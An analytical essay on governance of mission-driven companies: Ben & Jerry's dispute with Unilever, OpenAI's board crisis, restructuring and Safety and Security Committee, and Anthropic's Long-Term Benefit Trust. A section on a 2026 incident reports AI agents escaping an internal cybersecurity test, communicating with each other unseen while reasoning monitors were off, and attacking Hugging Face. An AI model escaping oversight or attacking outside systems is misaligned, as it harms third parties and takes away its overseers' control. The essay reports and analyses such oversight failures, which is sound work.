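The open conflict began over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections to let his licence lapse at the end of 2022. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the company's announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors publicly disowned that sentence.

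At least six American states responded by ordering their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, even though the directors had tried to stop the sales.

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 for breaching the sale contracts and settled that December. Unilever agreed, among other things, to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations and several social media posts about Israel. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably in refusing Mittal's first choice of recipients. Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's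 activism (Fortune, 2026). In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying its trustees were resisting an audit.

Later that year Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left two directors, both appointees of the parent company. Magnum reportedly plans to appoint a new independent chair, who will then choose new colleagues. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge the bylaw changes, and their lawsuit was still under way in May.

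The 2000 contracts gave the directors a veto, and for two decades Unilever acted as if it could not remove them. Magnum removed them within weeks by changing the bylaws. If the court finds that Magnum had the right to do this, the directors were never as secure as people believed.

### The case against insulated directors

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, call directors of this kind "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors can replace ordinary directors who destroy value, and companies can pay those directors in ways that reward profit. Nobody outside the group can replace the guardians, and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to measure and reward. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

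Critics usually expect directors of mission-led companies to do too little for the mission because they will bend to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter argue that directors may also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission. They find this "double trouble" at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Unilever suffered boycotts and lawsuits, and the ice cream stayed on sale in Israel. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything, Altman kept his job, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start rival companies.

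Other companies are also under mission-driven control. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. In each case self-appointed people are in charge, but they need the company's profits to pay for a school or medical research, so they want much the same thing as the investors. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require it to give up profitable products. Fried and Reiter see some merit in a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the trustees who elect directors, but they accept that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

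They rightly warn that insulating directors does not make them wise, but the evidence for investor losses is weaker than it looks. They write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the boycott announcement. Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and rising commodity prices were the cause given in the headline of the news report they cite. OpenAI's investors were not wiped out as feared. An employee share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

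Another explanation for the harm to the mission is that both boards overestimated what they could enforce. Altman kept his job because investors and staff reversed the board's decision, and the sales in Israel continued because Unilever controlled the assets. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. They also argue that the boycott had little to do with the company's historical mission, which its charter called "nonpartisan" and which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity. If so, a more precise mandate might have prevented the conflict without making the directors answerable to investors.

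### Amoral drift and the power of executives

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have the opposite worry, that public companies gradually shed their social commitments, which they call "amoral drift." Suppose a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by polluting more, and offers shareholders a high price. Many of them may dislike the plan, but each knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the dirtier strategy before a bidder appears. Founders can resist by taking power away from shareholders, for example by giving some shares extra votes or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's.

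OpenAI had a board meant to defend its mission against investors and staff, but the board still lost to them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to pressure from OpenAI's "superstakeholders" rather than from dispersed shareholders, which OpenAI did not have. These superstakeholders were its employees and Microsoft, who supplied things the company could not replace.

This account explains the OpenAI board's defeat in 2023 well, but it fits Ben & Jerry's less well. The independent directors there became more willing to confront the company's owner over the years rather than drifting, and removing them took a change of bylaws. Drift may better describe what happens after such a defeat, when the company chooses new directors who know how their predecessors fared. OpenAI's replacement directors came mostly from government and the technology industry.

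In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) drew five early lessons from the crisis. He argued that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives" (quoted in Board Agenda). He thought no one had yet designed a structure that could prevent amoral drift. He also argued that independent directors would need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions, and that companies should try to make safety profitable where they could.

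His last lesson was that boards need directors with "cognitive distance", meaning that they see the risks differently from the people who build the technology. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too little because it contained so many AI experts, and he suspected that its more business-minded successor might also have too little. He also warned that corporate governance can help for a time, but only governments can manage catastrophic risks in the long run.

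The two cases support his point about executives particularly well. Investors couldn't vote out OpenAI's directors, but the directors relied on Altman to tell them what the company was doing, and they learned of its most important product from social media. At Ben & Jerry's, the chief executive answered to Unilever and controlled the staff and the website, so he could rewrite the board's own announcement. A board can have full authority over the mission and still lack the information to use it or the people to carry out its decisions.

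Constraining investors and executives would not have been enough at OpenAI, because the staff could still leave. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will provoke another crisis soon, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor or start their own company. The threat of departures can thus discourage directors from using powers they still hold, long after a crisis. It probably matters less for smaller interventions, since a board asks much less of employees when it delays one model than when it dismisses a chief executive they want to keep.

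### Whether wider support would have saved the decision

OpenAI's directors represented nobody but themselves, and nine in ten staff sided against them. Staff were the obvious constituency for a board to represent, because they knew the technology and would have had to carry on the work. Directors who represented them would therefore probably not have held out either.

OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake. The share sale that later valued the company at $80 billion was one of their few chances to turn their shares into cash. After Sam Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to pull out of such deals and considered marking the company's value down to zero. Staff had little reason to fear losing their jobs, since their skills were scarce and they had a standing offer from Microsoft.

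The employees may have signed for reasons other than money. Some may have thought that AI would be in safer hands at OpenAI than at Microsoft, and the board had given them little explanation that might have changed their minds. But when the cautious choice would cost employees a fortune, their opposition is poor evidence that the choice is wrong. Employees can still be an excellent source of warnings about a model, especially when they speak against their own financial interest.

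Companies could try to change that interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. Such awards usually pay out after three years, which may be too soon for the harm to show, and a board that has itself drifted from the mission could set easy goals. The chapter also considers special bonds that cost the company more if it abandons its mission. The company could use the proceeds to pay staff in cash instead of shares, but few investors may want to buy the bonds. Under either scheme, employees could leave for a rival that pays in ordinary shares.

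A board with employee representatives would probably have learned before 17 November that the staff would not accept Altman's removal. It might then have explained itself better, approached Microsoft first, or left him in place. Leaving him in place seems at least as likely as the other two, so wider representation could have saved the board but not its decision to remove him. Directors chosen by AI safety organisations, one of the options that McDonnell and Rozenshtein list, might have voted to stand firm, but they could not have supplied the engineers or servers that the company needed.

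Outside support would have helped most if it had come from someone whose consent the company needed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. SoftBank, a major investor, was making new funding conditional on a restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to approve the plan, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general held no shares, did not depend on the staff's goodwill, and had months to negotiate. Even so, the investors got the cap on their profits removed.

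## OpenAI: a nonprofit committee that can halt a release

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their leverage to keep a veto over unsafe releases inside OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group PBC. The day before, OpenAI had signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office (2025). It covers who appoints the company's directors, what those directors may consider and who can halt a model's release. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same commitments and listed them in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

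### Class N stock and the power to appoint

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N common stock. As long as it holds these shares, paragraph 2 gives its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. Microsoft owned roughly 27 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed but cannot appoint any directors. The Foundation also owned 26 per cent of the ordinary equity, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its right to choose the board does not depend on that stake, so it keeps control even if sales of new shares dilute that stake.

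Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but it is not the only party that can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, the PBC's charter also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. They can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. At the holdings OpenAI published, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about nine-tenths of all the other shares, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors could therefore punish a director who cost them money, but they would struggle to take over the board this way.

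Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create other stock that can vote for directors, except Class B shares, and to amend its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. OpenAI's finance chief has told staff that the company will list on a stock exchange in 2027 or sooner. Because of these vetoes, new public stockholders could not acquire the right to choose the board unless the Foundation agreed.

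The Foundation might agree, however. Paragraph 2 also lets it give up the Class N stock, which would end its rights under paragraphs 2 and 7. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost their seats when the owner changed the bylaws without them. OpenAI's structure guards against that move, but it doesn't stop the Foundation's board from choosing to give up its power.

### A duty to consider only the mission

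Paragraph 8 replaces a PBC's usual duty to balance several interests with a stricter rule for "safety and security issues". On those issues the directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' returns or anything else. The rule is in the PBC's charter and also covers the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

Suppose a model's safeguards still fail against some skilled attackers, and three more months of work would cost the company $4 billion in revenue. The directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh that revenue against the danger, and the safe harbour will probably protect them whichever way they decide. OpenAI's directors may not consider the revenue. Before the restructuring, the mission came ahead of commercial interests in every decision, as described in Not For Private Gain, a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general. It now takes priority only in decisions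 about safety and security.

Nobody outside the company knows how broad that category is. It must include releasing a model that can attack computer networks, but it might not include a military contract or a decision to move computing power from safety research to a product. The coalition regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

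A director can also favour a quick release for the mission's sake, because delay postpones AI's benefits to humanity as well as its harms. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that they believe a safer future is one where power is broadly distributed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) connects this to the company's view that releasing AI widely can make it safer. A director who agrees could approve the doubtful model without considering revenue, but a director who cared about little except revenue could give the same explanation in the minutes. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on the attorneys general to require written records from the committee at the time of each important decision.

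It is not entirely certain that the rule is valid under Delaware law. Paragraph 8 relies on section 141(a), which lets a charter alter how a board manages the company, rather than on section 365(a), which contains the balancing duty. Whether a charter can remove that duty for one kind of decision appears untested. The most likely challenger is an investor angry about a delay, who would need a large enough holding to sue over the balancing duty and would still have to overcome the safe harbour.

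OpenAI makes a broader promise in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Paragraph 4 obliges the PBC to publish the Charter, but Delaware law gives the public no fiduciary claim against a PBC's directors. The Foundation's directors, by contrast, owe duties under paragraph 5 to the Foundation, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". Those beneficiaries are all of humanity, and the Delaware attorney general represents them.

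### The committee's powers

When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May of that year, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. In September 2024 the board gave the committee power to oversee safety in its own right, and Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

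Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the Foundation. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice". The extent of that right depends on the contract and on the September 2024 board resolution, neither of which OpenAI has published. California's attorney general must receive the contract and any important amendments.

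The committee's strongest power, set out in paragraph 11, is to require further safeguards, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds itself, in its Preparedness Framework. Without this paragraph, managers could answer an objection by showing that the model had met the company's own standard. With it, the committee can decide that the standard is too low. This addresses a gap in California's SB 53, which lets a developer write itself an undemanding framework.

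The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, but paragraph 10 lets the chair observe all meetings of the board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security.

The committee's members face little legal risk from using these powers. An investor who lost money on a delayed model would find it hard to sue them, because they act as directors of the nonprofit. The investor might try to sue the Foundation instead, as the PBC's controller. In the Basho case, a Delaware court held an investor liable for how it used its vetoes, but that investor was forcing the company to accept its own financing terms. A charity's decision to turn down revenue for its mission would be much easier to defend.

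### Whether a contract can bind the board

Delaware law puts a corporation under the direction of its board, so it was once unclear whether a company could agree by contract to obey another organization's committee. The doubt came from a suit against Moelis & Company, an investment bank that later advised Jennings on OpenAI's restructuring. When the bank went public in 2014, it signed an agreement under which its board needed advance approval from the founder, Ken Moelis, for most important decisions. A pension fund that owned shares challenged the agreement. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that most of these vetoes were invalid, because a company that limits its board's authority so severely must do so in its charter.

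The legislature changed the law a few months later. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, which took effect in August 2024, lets a corporation promise a current or future stockholder that it will take certain actions only with the consent of particular people or bodies. The corporation must receive something in return, and its board decides how much is enough. The contract cannot conflict with the charter or contain a term that would be illegal in a charter. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the pension fund had waited too long to sue, so the court did not decide whether the older law had allowed the vetoes.

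OpenAI's contract seems to fit section 122(18) comfortably. The Foundation is a stockholder, its committee is a body whose consent the PBC can agree to obtain, and paragraph 8 of the memorandum puts a compatible rule in the charter. If the PBC released a model after the committee refused consent, the Foundation could ask a court to enforce the contract. The statute does not excuse directors from their fiduciary duties, so stockholders could still challenge the PBC's board for agreeing to the veto or for how it complied, but they would have to show more than the veto's existence.

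Enforcement is the weak point, because the Foundation's board would have to sue a company that most of its members also direct. Either attorney general could press the Foundation to act, but would first have to learn of the breach, and a model that already has millions of users is hard to recall.

### How a model reaches the committee

Test results pass from researchers to the Safety Advisory Group, then to management and, for a major release, to the SSC. Bad news may not reach even the first report, because the engineers who notice strange behaviour may not see its importance or may treat it as a fault to repair. The people who write the reports also work to a launch deadline. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in 2026 and complained that rushing from one launch to the next allowed too little care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety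 practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

Managers have to recognise which decisions should go to the committee. This is easy for a public launch but harder when staff want to run another test, continue training or use a model inside the company, even though the committee's mandate covers "model development" as well as deployment. If managers and the committee understand "safety and security" differently, the committee may never hear about the decisions on which they disagree.

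The chair's right to information also has a gap. Paragraph 10 entitles Kolter to what the PBC's directors receive, so it gives him no claim to anything managers keep from them. This could plausibly happen at OpenAI, where Helen Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation a way to address the gap. The PBC must supply, without charge, the staff, research, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission. If they cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to directly question the engineers running a test, but it would need to know which test to ask about and have people with time to follow up on the answers.

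### Two formal delays

In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control under the new structure "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". He overlooked the nonprofit's failed attempt to do so by firing Altman in 2023. More recent evidence comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or data had held up a release in many other cases, and he reported no resistance from the company.

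Not For Private Gain (2026) reviews the memorandum point by point, quotes this testimony, and rates OpenAI as compliant with paragraph 11. Kolter's sworn account is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. But nobody has published which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

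The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A company that expects questions has a reason to gather the evidence before it asks for approval. An advisory council can ask the same questions, but the company can launch without answering them.

### Directors with two loyalties

By November 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. Any SSC member besides these two must therefore be a director of the company that the committee supervises.

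OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, since directors who hear a warning at the Foundation can act on it at the company, and two hostile boards might waste months on disputes like those at Ben & Jerry's. The drawback is that if the Foundation's board used its power to replace the company's directors, it would mostly be replacing its own members.

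To address the divided loyalties, paragraph 21 provides for annual training on the duties directors owe to each board, given by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgement.

Not For Private Gain counts Altman as the only director who works for OpenAI, so on a narrow definition the company meets the requirement easily. The coalition still rates it "potentially noncompliant" because it found that six of the ten directors in office in early September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and the bank BNY, which are OpenAI customers. Several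 directors' other businesses therefore depend on OpenAI's products. Under paragraph 8, they must disregard this dependence when they discuss safety. The ties do not show that anyone has voted for an unsafe release.

The Foundation also has a financial interest. It holds shares and a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could make the committee favour speed. The directors would not gain personally, because the money would go to charity, but they could easily persuade themselves that a richer Foundation serves the mission better.

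### Christiano's appointment

Both states called for a second director who would serve only the Foundation, but their terms differ slightly. California's paragraph 14 requires that within a year "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware's announcement calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board.

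If "current" refers to the day OpenAI signed, California's wording required one of the existing directors to leave the company's board. OpenAI seems to have read it that way at first, since *Our structure* promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving the Foundation exclusively. It later recruited Christiano from outside instead. This clearly satisfies Delaware's wording, and it satisfies California's if "current" means in office at the deadline. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move. Recruiting him left nine directors serving both the Foundation and the company, whereas moving an existing director would have reduced that number to eight.

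The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He is well qualified, having led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any evaluation of models.

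He is also more pessimistic than one might expect of a company's safety overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He describes these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also says that joining the board neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

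He is the second committee member who has no obligations to the company's stockholders and can question its researchers on technical points. The two can put a warning on the record, although they cannot outvote the rest of the board.

### The dispute over staff

Kolter, Christiano and their colleagues are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and had no chief executive as of early September. The coalition therefore considers OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13.

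Taylor gave OpenAI's view at the Musk trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not, and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", which is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety. There is still a reasonable case for keeping safety research in the PBC, because the people who built a model understand it best and a second safety laboratory inside the Foundation would duplicate their work.

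Paragraph 13 obliges the PBC to provide what the Foundation reasonably requires. That text alone does not support the critics' charge of a breach. If the committee has never asked for its own staff, the PBC may have broken no promise, and any failure would lie with the Foundation's directors. A few analysts who answered only to the committee could read test logs and interview engineers without having to repeat the research.

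### A test of oversight at Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test was an internal evaluation, and OpenAI had not released the models for this or any similar use. The incident therefore tests whether a committee best known for delaying launches can also oversee work done before a launch.

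Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. In May an OpenAI team noticed that agents in separate tests were communicating with one another, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation, and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company made a repair and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack came the following weekend, and OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

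So people inside the company had at least three chances to raise an alarm. The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, which concerns the period after the attack. If the committee knew about the signs and let the tests continue, its judgement was at fault. If nobody told it, the reporting system was at fault, and the committee's power to halt a release would have made no difference.

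A claim under Delaware's oversight duty depends on the same facts. In the first Boeing case, the court objected that directors heard about safety mainly when managers chose to mention it. An OpenAI stockholder who wanted to bring such a claim would ask for the board's papers from May to July to find out whether any rule required staff to send reports like the one of 27 June up to the board.

Not For Private Gain questions OpenAI's compliance with paragraph 8 because of the incident, and rates the company "potentially noncompliant". This is an inference from the outcome. Staff can misjudge a warning without considering stockholders, and no published document shows that anyone continued the tests to save money.

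OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitors. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that it had also published technical and independent reports on the attack and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In November it named four outside organisations that will assess its safeguards from within the company.

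These steps make an escape less likely and easier to detect, but none of them requires staff to tell the SSC about one. OpenAI also promised in August to update its Preparedness Framework, which dated from April 2025 and so did not mention the committee's new place in the Foundation or its agreed power to require safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that the company rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September without first writing down the safeguards for a model at that level, although the framework had envisaged that it would. The committee had to judge Astra's protections without a settled standard.

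### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general supervise charities, so they can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that in principle they could do so if the SSC let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

The memorandum makes California's supervision more regular. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. The attorney general may hire experts to examine such a transaction at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto it, but three weeks is enough time to prepare a lawsuit. Under paragraph 27, neither side can end the agreement alone.

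Paragraph 17 also requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not require other PBCs to report so often or to the public. OpenAI had not published its first report by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, which expected one around the anniversary in late October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published one. The coalition wants the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, though paragraph 17 does not specifically require any of this.

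California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, and sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards and of testing models they knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

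A court has not yet heard OpenAI's defense. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, and that the company would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI answered their subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the regular meetings under the memorandum did not give the state the information it wanted, which makes the committee's own access to information more important.

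The complaint also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It attributes the words to current and former OpenAI employees, and they match a sentence in Christiano's statement about joining the board. The state is using a Foundation director's published fears in a case against the Foundation. Other directors may conclude that candour is a legal risk, which would be bad for a safety committee.

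Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which apply to any business, so he does not have to prove that a director breached a fiduciary duty. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, the return of money improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants orders forcing OpenAI to change how it operates. If he wins them, a judge could set conditions on how the company tests its models, a subject the memorandum had entrusted to the SSC.

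## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of Anthropic's seven-seat board through a single share that pays them nothing. They are outsiders with no financial stake in the company. They choose directors and leave the decisions to them, and unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they cannot halt a release. How much control the trustees have depends largely on one of the board seats and on Anthropic's founders, who have a special share of their own.

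### Choosing directors instead of making decisions

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it started from externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people outside it. A dangerous model could harm the public, which can't negotiate with an AI developer as customers, staff and suppliers can. In Anthropic's view, the PBC form allowed its directors to protect the public but gave them little incentive to, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

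The trust influences Anthropic's products indirectly. Trustees elect and remove their directors. The whole board appoints and supervises the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and he and his managers decide how to train and release the company's AI model, Claude. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do so. Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

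The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports. In this role they resemble an advisory council, except that managers who ignore their advice know the trustees can change the board.

The trustees have a right to advance notice of some important actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary product release is neither, so the trustees may depend on directors or managers to tell them about a questionable one.

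Legally, the trust is a purpose trust. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue the trustees. A purpose trust serves an aim, here the same one as Anthropic's charter, so the law needs someone else to enforce it. The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the company can do so, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The passage, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, does not mention users or the wider public, on whose behalf the trustees are supposed to act.

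### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* says they consult Anthropic on these choices, so the company still has some influence over who supervises it.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By late October 2026, the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*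 that the fifth seat was empty. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was still a trustee when Bernanke joined that summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

Anthropic promised trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees cover the last three well, but none of them, unlike Christiano, made a career in AI safety. The newsletter writer thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be enough for choosing directors, but it's a weakness when the trustees have to judge whether those directors handled a technical warning sensibly, because they will need somebody else to explain the warning.

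The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and draw no salary from it. The trust's own share has no economic rights, so the trust doesn't profit when the company does. The OpenAI Foundation is less independent of the business it oversees, since it owns about a quarter of that business and most of its directors also sit on the business's board.

### From one seat to a majority

The trust began as the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which Anthropic wrote into its first major funding agreement in 2021. The company redesigned the committee before it had elected any directors. Anthropic then created a class of shares for the trust, Class T, whose power would grow as time passed and the company raised money. It promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Information reported that the trust controlled one of five seats at an early stage.

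The trust's first director was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. In May 2025 it added Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

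R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with only three of the board's seven directors, one short of a majority. Loops identifies the fourth by elimination as Chris Liddell, a former official in the first Trump White House, whose appointment Anthropic had announced without mentioning the trust. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston answers "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects a majority.

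The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. The trustees had waited years for a majority and had the right to fill the seat, but they left it empty for more than four months before the company went public.

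The trustees' choices have been conventional. A large company with no special mission might have picked the same people, but that doesn't make them unsuitable. Anthropic said Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company's chief executive has experience of holding back a valuable product until there is evidence that it is safe, and Anthropic's board may have to make a similar judgement.

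### What the listing added

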